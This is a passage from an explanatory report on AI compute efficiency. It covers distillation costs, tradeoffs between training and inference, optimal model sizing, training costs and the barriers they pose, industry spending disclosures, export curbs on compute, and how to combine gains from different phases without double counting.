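In ordinary pre-training, the target is only the token that came next, say "tea". In distillation, the teacher's probabilities also show that "coffee" would have been reasonable and "piano" would not, so each token can carry more information. This is one of several explanations for why distillation works, and researchers don't agree on the reason.

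In a simpler version of distillation, the teacher writes text, such as worked solutions, and the student trains on it in the ordinary way, without the teacher's probabilities. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* suggests that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were both distilled from larger models, though neither developer has confirmed it.

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, break the cost into three parts. With the usual rules of thumb, where S stands for the student and T for the teacher, the total is

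6 N_S D_S + 2 N_T D_S + 6 N_T D_T

The first term is the student's training, the second is the teacher's predictions on the student's text, and the third is the teacher's training. Suppose the model in the running example teaches a student with 50 billion parameters, and assume that 2 trillion tokens are enough for the student to match the teacher.

| Costs included | Total compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
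| Student's training | 0.6 × 10²⁴ |
| Student's training and teacher's predictions | 1.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Both, plus teacher's training | 2.2 × 10²⁴ |

Overtraining a model of this size to the same loss took 1.58 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Distillation takes over a third less compute than that if the teacher already exists, but 40% more if the developer has to train the teacher for this one student. With three such students, each one's share of the total is 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so distillation again takes less compute than overtraining.

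Busbridge and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments with students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, trained on up to 512 billion tokens. Whenever total compute included the teacher's training, ordinary pre-training gave a student of a given size a lower loss than distillation did for the same total. When a teacher already existed, distillation gave a lower loss up to a compute threshold that rose with the size of the student. Beyond that threshold, ordinary pre-training caught up.

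In distillation, improving the teacher past a certain point made the student worse, because the student could no longer imitate it well. These results are for prediction loss on English web text, so they don't show how well distillation passes on long reasoning, which is the use that matters most for recent small models.

Whether to count the compute used to train the teacher depends on the question. A company that also sells access to the teacher has a reason to train it anyway, so it can ignore that compute when deciding whether to add a student. An estimate of the compute needed to reach a capability from scratch must include it. A database that lists only the student's 0.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP would show a twofold gain in efficiency over the teacher, although producing the student also required the teacher's 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

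### How much inference replaces a tenfold cut in training

Overtraining and distillation use training compute to save inference compute, while search and repeated attempts do the reverse. *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) estimated how far each method can trade one kind of compute for the other at constant performance. It set the limit at the point where a small further saving in one kind would require an increase in the other more than six times as large, with both measured in orders of magnitude.

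| Method | Evidence from | Training compute | Inference compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtraining | Language models | 16× more | 5× less |
| Pruning | Image models | About 10× more | About 10× less |
| Searching over moves | The board game Hex | 40× less | 40× more |
| Repeated attempts, costly to check | Programming | 10× less | 28× more |
| Repeated attempts, cheap to check | Programming | 1,000× less | 1,000,000× more |

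The overtraining row is close to the worked example above, in which a model a fifth of the size took 21 times as much training. Pruning removes parameters after training. In one version, developers delete the 20% of parameters with the smallest values, reset the rest to their starting values, train again, and repeat. Cutting a model to a tenth of its size this way takes about 4.5 times the original training compute, since each round trains a smaller model than the last.

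Villalobos and Atkinson expected that, for most language tasks, a developer could cut training compute by a factor of 10 by using 10 to 100 times as much inference compute per answer. They excluded tasks that depend on specific facts, which a model can't work out by thinking longer. For tasks that break into steps, they thought cutting training compute by a factor of 100 might take 100 to 1,000 times as much inference compute. Combining methods helps less than multiplying their effects would suggest, because some methods, such as pruning and overtraining, get their savings the same way, by shrinking the model. They had little confidence in the millionfold figure, which extends a curve over twice the range of its data.

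Replacing training compute with inference compute reduces total compute only if the model gives few enough answers. Training the running example with a tenth of the compute would save 1.08 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If a 1,000-token answer then took 10 times as much compute as before, the extra inference would use up that saving after 600 million answers. At 100 times as much, it would do so after 55 million. The swap suits a research team with a few thousand hard problems much better than a company with a popular chatbot.

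These estimates predate reasoning models, but a 2026 MIRI study of inference scaling provides a newer check. Fernando Ruiloba Portilla grouped models by training compute and compared how many output tokens each group needed to score 70% on GPQA Diamond. Models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, and those trained with about 10²⁴ needed 1.6 million. He gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude (about 25-fold), in line with the 2023 range, but these token counts differ by a factor of 14.4, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude.

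The corrected figure is still in the range, though it measures tokens rather than compute. A model with ten times the training compute is usually larger, so each of its tokens takes more FLOP. If model size grew with the square root of training compute, as the Chinchilla rule recommends, the larger models would use 3.2 times as much compute per token. The smaller ones would then need only about 4.5 times as much inference compute to catch up, a more favorable tradeoff than any in the 2023 estimates. The groups also contain models from different developers and with different release dates, and training compute for most closed models is an estimate, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training compute.

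The rate also varies by task. In the same study, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, with nine times the training compute of gpt-oss-20b, gained about five times as much per additional token on SciCode, a test of scientific programming. On tau2-bench, which tests the use of tools, the smaller model gained more. The kind of training a developer cuts also matters. If Ord's disputed estimates are right, inference can replace reinforcement learning much more easily than it can replace pre-training.

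### Choosing a model's size with repeated attempts in mind

A developer who plans to sample many answers per question should take this into account before pre-training. Under a fixed inference budget, a model half the size can make twice as many attempts. Roberts and colleagues built this into the Chinchilla formula by adding a term for k, the number of attempts:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β + G / k^γ

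Here L measures failure on a task rather than prediction loss on ordinary text, and G and γ are fitted parameters. The aim is to find the values of N, D and k that minimize L while keeping 6ND within a training budget and 2Nk within an inference budget. A second version predicts pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right, and accounts for differences in problem difficulty.

They fitted both versions to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters, tested on eight simple tasks such as completing a passage or answering elementary science questions. Under both versions, the recommended models are far smaller than under Chinchilla's rule and are trained on far more text. As a check, they fitted both versions to 85 existing models and used them to predict the results of 21 heavily overtrained ones. The average error was 2.8% for the first version and 8.4% for the second,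 and both predicted somewhat better results than the models achieved.

With equal budgets, the best overtrained model beat the best conventional one on all eight tasks. On arithmetic reasoning questions, a model with 37 million parameters reached 57.9%, against 18.4% for one with 901 million. Much of the gap is due to the inference budget, which allowed the small model 27 attempts and the large one a single attempt. A user who couldn't identify the right answer among those attempts would see a much smaller advantage. The larger model was also short of data, since by the 6ND rule its training budget covered only about five tokens per parameter, a quarter of Chinchilla's recommendation.

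Small models were still preferable after fine-tuning on three of the tasks, but by a smaller margin. This is consistent with earlier work in which overtrained models were harder to fine-tune, a drawback that doesn't show up when only base models are compared.

Roberts and colleagues extend their curves to 10²⁵ FLOP, about 400,000 times the largest training budget they tested. The direction of their advice is believable at that scale, because attempts that use less compute are worth more when a developer needs more of them, and because commercial developers already overtrain. The recommended sizes are much less believable, because the Chinchilla formula tends to overestimate the value of extra text at extreme ratios, as Sardana's team found, and this version has the same problem. Easy tasks also don't reveal which problems very small models have no chance of solving, and more attempts don't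 help with those. MIRI cites work by Huang and colleagues on a critical size below which a model fails to learn rare and complex tasks even with unlimited data, because common tasks use up its capacity.

Commercial reasoning models also use most of their extra compute for longer answers rather than independent attempts. The formula has no term for answer length, so its best value of k is of little help in choosing the size of a model that reasons for 50,000 tokens. Roberts's team plans to run tests on larger models and account for inference costs more realistically.

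### Why the two budgets might be similar

Ege Erdil argues in Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* that if developers can trade training compute for inference compute, and one budget is much larger than the other, moving compute towards the smaller one reduces the total. In his example, a company uses 1 unit of compute to train a model and 100 to serve it. If ten times as much training compute lets it serve the same quality with a tenth of the inference compute, it can use 10 units for each, and the total falls from 101 to 20.

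The general rule allows for uneven exchange rates. Let T be training compute and I inference compute, and suppose that cutting training by β orders of magnitude requires α more orders of magnitude of inference. Every combination of the form

(T × 10^(−βt), I × 10^(αt))

gives the same performance, whatever the value of t. At the cheapest combination, a small change in t leaves the total unchanged, so αI = βT. Training should therefore get a share α / (α + β) of the total, and inference the rest. With Villalobos and Atkinson's rate for most language tasks, β is 1 and α is between 1 and 2, so training should get between half and two thirds. For one budget to be ten times the other, the exchange rate would have to be ten to one.

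With overtraining alone, the rate at which extra training compute saves inference compute varies with model size, as the running example shows. At 50 billion parameters, making the model 1% smaller saves 1% of the serving compute and adds about 0.9% to the training compute. By Erdil's rule, this size is best when serving takes 0.9 times as much compute as training, which happens at about 14 trillion tokens. At 30 billion parameters, the same 1% reduction adds 2.6% to the training compute, so that size is best when serving takes 2.6 times as much compute as training. At 20 billion, the ratio is nine. A developer with enormous demand and no other way to shrink the model would therefore be right to use most of its compute for inference.

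Erdil accepts that known methods could run out in this way, and considers this the most likely way for his conclusion to fail. He replies that developers have several methods and may find more. The argument also assumes that developers know in advance how much people will use a model, and that a FLOP costs the same in training and inference. If a FLOP costs more in inference, the rule applies to spending instead of compute, and the developer should choose an even smaller model. Compute also gets cheaper over time, which favours inference because most of it happens later.

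The rule compares the compute used to train a model with the compute used to serve that same model, so it doesn't directly predict how a company divides all its chips. Most of a company's research compute goes to work other than final training runs, according to Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. The rule is most useful for checking a plan for one model. If a developer expects serving to take 50 times as much compute as training, the model is probably too large, unless the developer has already used up the ways to make it smaller.

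## Costing a new model and seeing why training is a barrier

The 6ND rule estimates the compute for one successful training run. Before releasing a new model, its developer also pays for experiments, failed runs, models it chose not to release, data, practice tasks, staff, and chips held for months, some of them idle. To use a better pre-training method, a developer must pay many of these costs again, whereas an operator can often apply a better serving method to the models it already runs.

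### From FLOP to dollars

Epoch AI converts training compute into money with this formula:

cost = FLOP / (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that training achieves. Nvidia's H800 chip peaks at 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second. At 25% utilisation and $2 an hour per chip, pre-training the running example (1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP) takes 1.35 million chip-hours and costs $2.7 million. Epoch AI allows for utilisation of 15–35% and prices of $1.50 to $3, which puts the cost between $1.4 million and $6.7 million.

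Frontier training runs are far bigger than the running example. The largest known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4 (2025), used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly 400 times as much. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts the cost of the Grok 4 run at around $500 million.

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year. Better chips explain most of the difference, since their performance per dollar improves 1.49-fold a year, and 5 divided by 1.49 is about 3.4. If the cost of the largest runs kept growing 3.5-fold a year after Grok 4, a run one year later would have cost about $1.75 billion, but there seems to be no public estimate for a 2026 run to check this against.

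### What the rest of the research budget buys

OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that only about a tenth went to the final training runs of models it released, such as GPT-4.5. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models it never released.

Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), disclosed their research compute spending when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026, which made it possible to check whether OpenAI was unusual. Epoch AI estimated the cost of the models each company released, allowing a quarter's delay between spending and release, and divided it by that company's disclosed total.

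| Company | Research compute spending | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |

Final runs here include post-training. The shares are uncertain, and MiniMax's depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%. The shares also measure spending rather than FLOP. Final runs probably make up a larger share of FLOP, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

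If these shares applied to the running example, its $2.7 million run would imply $12 million to $28 million of research compute, before staff and other costs. In Epoch AI's breakdown of total expenses in 2025, research compute made up 45% at MiniMax and 59% at Z.ai, while staff made up 15% and 23%, respectively.

### Anthropic's $8.95 billion

Anthropic published the prospectus for its share sale in October 2026. The table follows Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* and gives amounts in billions of dollars. The last two rows are the outlet's estimates.

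| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1.16 | 16.29 |
| All compute and infrastructure | 2.33 | 8.95 |
| Serving paying customers, at most | 1.02 | 2.38 |
| Free use of Claude, at most | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | 1.20 | 5.93 |

At most 27% of the compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to serving paying customers, down from 44% a year earlier. This is an upper limit because the calculation counts all cost of revenue as compute. Serving free users took up to another 7%, which leaves at least 66% for everything else.

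That 66% includes experiments and a lot of inference as well as training runs. The inference comes from Anthropic's own staff using Claude and from the practice attempts that reinforcement learning needs. Internal use can grow very quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was recently doubling about every month.

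If Anthropic's final runs took the same share of research compute as those of the three companies above, they cost $0.6 billion to $1.3 billion, or 6–15% of its total compute spending. Anthropic would then have spent roughly two to five times as much on serving Claude as on them. This is a rough guess, because the shares come from other companies and earlier years. Anthropic treats its compute as a single pool and doesn't disclose how it decides the split.

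The serving share also depends on how much compute Anthropic could get. It reports that customer demand has consistently exceeded its compute, and it buys much of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. Compute spending rose to $9.9 billion in the third quarter, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3*. About $5 billion of capacity came from short-term deals, which cost significantly more than multi-year contracts.

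### The money barrier

Development is a fixed cost, so what it adds to the price of each token depends on how many tokens the developer sells. A $500 million training run adds $50 per million tokens if the model serves 10 trillion, and 50 cents if it serves a quadrillion. A company with few customers can't recover that cost at competitive prices, even if its model is just as good and as cheap to run.

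Anthropic's accounts show how much sales volume matters to covering the compute used to develop models. In the first half of 2025, the company had about $0.14 billion of revenue left after serving costs, but spent at least $1.2 billion on compute for training, research and internal use. A year later it had $13.9 billion left, more than twice what it spent on that compute, though it still made an operating loss after staff, partner fees and other costs. MiniMax's revenue in the first nine months of 2025 was $53 million, well under half its research compute spending. Z.ai's revenue in the first half of that year covered about 15% of its research compute spending.

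Investors can cover the gap for a while. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's case that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. But Anthropic owes many of its payments whether or not it uses the capacity. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that misjudging the growth rate by one year could bankrupt a company in Anthropic's position.

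The financial barrier is much lower for a developer content with an older level of performance. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that less than three years after GPT-4 came out, a single site could do more than 20 such runs every month. A company that needs only one can rent a small fraction of a site that size, though it will still be far behind the frontier when the run finishes.

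### The time barrier

Developers can't apply an improvement to pre-training until their next pre-training run. By the earlier estimate, pre-training methods improve two- to threefold a year for developers whose compute keeps growing. At that rate, a new base model would be 1.4 to 1.7 times more efficient than one trained six months earlier, and two to three times more efficient than one trained a year earlier.

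Developers have to wait before a training run can start. They need chips, and a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. Security concerns can also delay training. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed training a powerful model for this reason, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks*.

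Frontier training runs have also been getting longer, by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. Epoch AI argues that runs longer than about nine months make little sense, because chips and methods improve so quickly that a developer would do better to start later with better ones. If this trend continues, frontier runs will reach that length in about 2027, after which developers can add training compute only by using more or faster chips.

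### The risk barrier

A method that works in a small experiment may fail in the full run. Suppose it would make a run g times cheaper if it worked, and p is the chance that it does. If it fails, the developer has to repeat the run with the old method, at cost C. The expected cost of trying it is

C / g + (1 − p) × C

This is less than C only if p is greater than 1 / g. For a method with the 1.4-fold gain of the Muon optimiser, the developer would need to be at least 71% sure. For a tenfold gain, 10% would be enough. Developers can lower these thresholds by stopping a bad run early, but they still need good evidence for a modest improvement before risking a large run on it. A test at a hundredth of the scale costs $5 million when the full run costs $500 million, which helps explain how spending on experiments comes to exceed spending on final runs in research budgets.

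Post-training carries less of this risk, because a failed attempt leaves the base model intact and the team can try again.

Training can fail because of hardware as well as methods. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei chips in 2025, failed, and had to delay its release, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025). A run that goes to plan can still produce a disappointing model. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was a very large pre-trained model, but Josh You of Epoch AI believes that OpenAI found it worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic, as he said in *Where have the really big AI models gone?* on the AI news site Transformer.

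### Why GPT-5 took less training than GPT-4.5

GPT-5 came out in August 2025, six months after GPT-4.5. It probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which would make it the first numbered GPT to use less than its predecessor. Each earlier whole-number generation had used about 100 times as much as the one before. Transformer calculates that another such step would have taken 10²⁷ FLOP, twice the estimate for Grok 4.

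Epoch AI explains the change with illustrative costs. Before reasoning models, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, say $200 million and $2 million. New post-training techniques then made it possible to reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training:

- Old approach: $200 million + $2 million = $202 million
- New approach: $20 million + $2 million = $22 million

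Those savings don't explain why OpenAI didn't apply the new techniques to GPT-4.5 itself. Doing so should have produced an even better model, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked time. Scaling up post-training requires designing and collecting good training data and running many experiments, each of which needs more compute on a larger model. Anthropic was ahead in coding, and customers had expected a GPT-5 since 2023, so OpenAI scaled up post-training as far as it could on a smaller model. A smaller model is also cheaper to serve, but Epoch AI is unsure how much that mattered, since OpenAI could have distilled a larger one.

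This account is an inference from outside the company, but it fits what other developers did. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute. The fivefold yearly growth applies to the largest training runs, which didn't always produce the best models.

GPT-5 was probably not cheaper to develop, despite its smaller final training run. OpenAI's spending on research compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so experiments may have cost more than the smaller run saved.

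Epoch AI expected the saving to be temporary, because post-training was growing too fast to stay a small part of the total. Tripling post-training spending raises the total by 18% when post-training costs $2 million out of $22 million, but doubles the total when it costs as much as pre-training. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would need much more training compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5, unless good data or practice tasks ran short.

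OpenAI has since released GPT-6 models, but there seems to be no public estimate of their training compute, so outsiders can't check the prediction. OpenAI did have more compute to use. According to Epoch AI, it committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

### Building on existing weights

A developer can avoid a new pre-training run by improving a model it already has. In November 2026, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. Its next flagship, with about 3 trillion parameters, was behind schedule. Z.ai claims that a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with 2 trillion to 3 trillion parameters. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports this claim but no test of it.

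A company with no base model can start from an open one, as Cursor did with Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. This removes almost all of the cost barrier to pre-training, along with the risk that the run fails. But the company then depends on whoever trained the base. If that developer is late with its next model or stops publishing weights, the companies building on its models have to wait or find another base. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that Alibaba keeps its best models closed, and that Meta, once the best-known advocate of open models, had backed away from releasing its largest ones.

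Both approaches also leave the original pre-training methods in place. A team can add skills to a two-year-old base model, but it can't give the model a more efficient attention design without a lot of new training.

### Learning from a rival's model

Distilling a rival's model requires little data. DeepSeek distilled its reasoning model R1 into smaller Qwen models with 800,000 examples, or about 4 billion tokens. Training a 32-billion-parameter model once on that data takes about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP by the 6ND rule, less than a four-thousandth of the compute used to pre-train Qwen2.5-32B.

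| Model | Competition maths (AIME) | School competition maths (MATH) | Science (GPQA Diamond) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, 7 billion parameters | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model keeps most of the teacher's score on MATH but little more than a third of it on AIME, so the apparent efficiency gain depends heavily on the test. Matching distillation's effect on MATH scores would take several orders of magnitude more pre-training, compared with only several times more for GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation reduces the compute needed for a broad set of abilities several-fold, which would narrow a tenfold gap but not close it. Distilled models may also be worse at recalling facts.

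The owner of a teacher model can refuse to let others distill it. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude, which could amount to 100 billion tokens or more. In September 2026, it linked nearly 200 million exchanges to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Moonshot denies that distillation explains the performance of its Kimi K3 model and credits changes to the architecture. Anthropic and OpenAI now try to detect and block distillation. In a Reuters report carried by The Business Times, an anonymous source said Moonshot had turned to Google's and Meta's models instead.

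A developer can also copy methods instead of outputs. After OpenAI announced o1, several companies built reasoning models within months. But a developer that learns of a better pre-training method on the day a rival's model comes out still has to do a new training run, which Epoch AI estimates takes about three months, and the rival keeps improving in the meantime. Neither MiniMax nor Z.ai, both followers, spends most of its research compute on final runs, which suggests that copying doesn't remove the need for experiments.

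### What happens when the compute is cut off

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 gives some idea of which phases need large amounts of compute. It requires overseas data centres to have a licence to supply Chinese companies with advanced computing power above roughly the equivalent of 750 Nvidia H100 chips. At 25% utilisation, 750 H100s could pre-train the running example in about 75 days. Pre-training DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which took about 10²⁵ FLOP, would take them 20 months. The limit therefore leaves ample room for a modest post-training project but not for pre-training a flagship model.

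Moonshot is especially exposed because it rents most of its training compute abroad. It released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. According to a person familiar with its operations, it expects the usual six months between major releases to become 12 or more if it loses all overseas access, which could delay Kimi K4 until around the middle of 2027. Operators already supplying such companies have until 17 February 2027 to obtain permission, and US officials will consider requests case by case.

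In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution argues that blocking distillation hurts sooner, because it affects the post-training of interim releases, while limits on remote compute hurt the big pre-training runs that flagships need. The delay to Z.ai's flagship, GLM-5.5, suggests that blocking distillation can also hold up flagships, since they need post-training too. One person familiar with the model blamed its lateness partly on safeguards against distillation, and said the chip rule could now push it into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

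There aren't yet enough Chinese chips to serve as a substitute. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Paul Triolo, a consultant who also spoke to VOA, thinks 2027 will be critical in showing whether Huawei-based systems can sustain long training runs. Chan expects the gap with leading US models to widen in the near term.

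### Whether capability spreads or concentrates

So far, followers have stayed fairly close. In October 2026, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of cyber abilities was Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which matched the score the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Z.ai has far less compute than the leading companies. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as Z.ai and MiniMax combined.

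Methods whose benefit grows with scale should favour the largest developers, by an amount that depends on how fast the benefit grows. If one company trains with ten times as much compute as another, a method that helps equally at every scale leaves the gap at tenfold. A method whose advantage grew as fast as the Transformer's did over the LSTM in small experiments would widen the gap to 24-fold, measured by the compute the old method would need to match each company's results. The best recent design tested by Chen and colleagues would widen it only to about 11-fold. Unless there is another advance like the Transformer, the largest companies' lead in training will come mostly from having more chips, with scale-dependent methods adding a little.

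Followers also have no obvious advantage in finding new methods. A shortage of compute may push them towards bolder ideas, since they lose less when a run fails, but they can run fewer experiments to test those ideas at scale. Large companies can also copy whatever smaller ones publish. Epoch AI points out that modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google.

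Cheap adjustment therefore spreads existing abilities, usually within months, as long as somebody keeps releasing good base models or keeps a strong teacher model available. It does much less to help a developer that is behind take the lead. Even a developer that catches up needs chips to serve its customers. Kimi K3 came close to the best American systems, but Moonshot then had to pause new subscriptions because demand exceeded its compute, according to Semafor's *Demand for Chinese AI strains compute*.

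## Adding the phases together without double counting

Suppose that in one year methods for training a model become three times as efficient, and so do methods for running it. Multiplying the two gives a ninefold gain, but the developer's total compute falls only threefold, because training and inference are separate costs and separate costs add. If T and I are the original amounts of training and inference compute, and a and b are the two efficiency gains, then

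overall gain = (T + I) / (T/a + I/b)

The combined gain can't exceed the larger of a and b. When the running example has served 6 trillion tokens, training and inference each account for half the total, so a tenfold gain in training alone cuts the total by a factor of only 1.8.

Multiplication works for factors of a single cost, such as the number of operations in a training run and the price of each operation.

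### A procedure

1. Choose a capability, a cost and two dates. "The dollar cost of training a model as good as GPT-2, in 2019 and 2026" is precise enough to work with.
2. Measure the total fall in that cost before trying to explain it.
3. List everything that changed between the two dates, including chips and prices.
4. Assign each change to the one phase whose cost it lowers. If the chosen cost covers several phases, work out each phase separately and add the results.
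5. Multiply two factors only if each gives the same gain with or without the other. Otherwise, measure them together.
6. Compare the product with the total from step 2. If the product is too large, some gains overlap. If it is too small, something is missing from the list.

Agreement in step 6 is weak evidence for the individual factors, because an overestimate of one can hide an underestimate of another.

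### GPT-2 for $73

Nanochat, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's open project for training small language models, provides an unusually clean example. In January 2026, one of its models beat OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 on CORE, a score that combines 22 benchmarks. *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100* puts GPT-2's original training cost at about $43,000, for 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips running for 168 hours at $8 an hour each. Karpathy's run took 3.04 hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips, which rent for about $24 an hour together, so it cost $73. The cost fell roughly 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year.

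CORE tests the base model, before post-training, and the cost covers only training, so every gain except cheaper hardware belongs to pre-training. Steve Byrnes gives a rough breakdown of the total in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. The shares below are on a logarithmic scale, so factors that multiply can be added.

| Source of gain | Factor | Share of the total | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
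| Cheaper hardware | 6× | 28% | A general trend of 30% a year, applied to seven years |
| Learning methods, such as the optimiser and model design | 5× | 25% | A guess informed by published experiments |
| Optimisation, meaning code that makes fuller use of the chips | 2.5× | 14% | A guess |
| Better data | 8× | 33% | A guess |

Only the 600-fold total comes from the two training runs. Byrnes chose factors that multiply to 600, so the last step of the procedure can't test them. He says he did not check them in detail.

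Operation counts provide a partial test of Byrnes's factors. nanochat's *Leaderboard* gives 4.33 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for the $73 run. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) cites Epoch AI's estimate of 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP for GPT-2. The nanochat run therefore needed about 44 times fewer operations, and each operation cost about 13 times less. Byrnes's factors for learning methods and data, which reduce the number of operations, multiply to 40, close to the 44. His factors for hardware and optimisation, which reduce the cost of each operation, multiply to 15, close to the 13.

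The division within each pair is still a guess. Using a rate of 30% a year for the first four years and Epoch AI's newer rate of 49% for the last three raises the hardware factor to 9.4, which leaves a factor of only 1.4 for optimisation.

Patel and Han's separate gains from recipes and data, at a similar scale, multiply to 44, the same as nanochat's gain. But changing both together gave only about a 15-fold gain. nanochat uses newer methods than they tested, which could explain the difference, but the match between the two figures is partly luck.

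The comparison is also somewhat biased in nanochat's favor. Karpathy adjusted the size of his model and the length of its training to just pass GPT-2's CORE score. OpenAI did not train GPT-2 to reach a CORE score as cheaply as possible, since CORE did not yet exist. Neither cost includes the experiments before the final run.

### Measuring one change after another

After the $73 run, contributors kept reducing the time needed to match GPT-2 on the same eight chips. nanochat records each step, so these factors come from timed runs.

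| Main change | Hours | Speed-up over the previous run |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 baseline | 3.04 | – |
| Eight-bit arithmetic in most layers | 2.91 | 1.04× |
| Larger batches of text for each update | 2.76 | 1.05× |
| A new data set, Nvidia's ClimbMix | 2.02 | 1.37× |
| Changes found by an automated research program | 1.80 | 1.12× |

The speed-ups multiply to the total of 1.69 because each run started from the one before. Making the changes in a different order could give each a different factor, but the total would stay the same. The new data accounts for about 60% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Karpathy had tried several other data sets, including well-regarded ones, and each had made the results worse.

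Even these factors aren't exact. Some runs also changed the model's depth or the length of training. When Karpathy repeated the ClimbMix run seven times with identical settings, the CORE scores ranged from 0.251 to 0.268, and three of the seven fell below GPT-2's 0.2565. He accepted the record because the average was just above GPT-2's score. That much noise makes it hard to tell how much of a 4% or 5% speed-up is real.

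### Gains that enter the total twice

Lower-precision arithmetic needs both a chip that supports it and software that keeps the model accurate. Suppose a new chip does eight-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones. An analyst who compares the new chip's eight-bit speed with the old chip's 16-bit speed has already counted the doubling as a hardware gain. If the analyst then credits the software with the same doubling, a twofold gain becomes fourfold. Byrnes prefers to count all of it as hardware. Counting it as software is equally valid if the analyst compares both chips at 16 bits. The actual gain can be much smaller than the chip's specifications suggest. In nanochat it was 4%, partly because the model learned slightly less from each training step.

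Distillation can lower costs in two phases. Suppose again that the running example teaches a student with 50 billion parameters, which matches it after training on 2 trillion tokens. The student needs half as much compute to train and half as much to run, and multiplying these gives a fourfold gain. But consider the compute needed to produce each model and serve 6 trillion tokens:

| | Producing the model (FLOP) | Serving 6 trillion tokens (FLOP) | Total (FLOP) |
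|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 2.4 × 10²⁴ |
| Student, if the teacher already exists | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 0.6 × 10²⁴ | 1.6 × 10²⁴ |
| Student, including the teacher's training | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 0.6 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |

The overall gain is 1.5-fold if the teacher already exists. If the developer has to train the teacher for this purpose, the total rises by 17%.

It is harder to judge whether gains from pre-training and post-training can be multiplied, because both can lower the training compute needed for the same capability. MacAskill and Moorhouse start from 4.5-fold yearly growth in training compute, then multiply by three for better pre-training and by three again for post-training. They conclude that the best models improve as if training compute grew more than 30-fold a year. The factor of three for post-training is Anthropic's informal estimate.

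The two factors of three measure different things, since the first is based on prediction loss, which post-training hardly affects. But multiplying them assumes that post-training helps a model equally whether its pre-training was old or new. The product could be too high or too low. Synthetic data, which MacAskill and Moorhouse list under post-training, also improves pre-training, so some gains may be counted twice. But better pre-training can also make reinforcement learning more productive, as it did in Shen and colleagues' chess experiments, which would make the product too low. Many post-training methods also use more inference compute, and the part of the improvement that comes from this extra compute isn't an efficiency gain.

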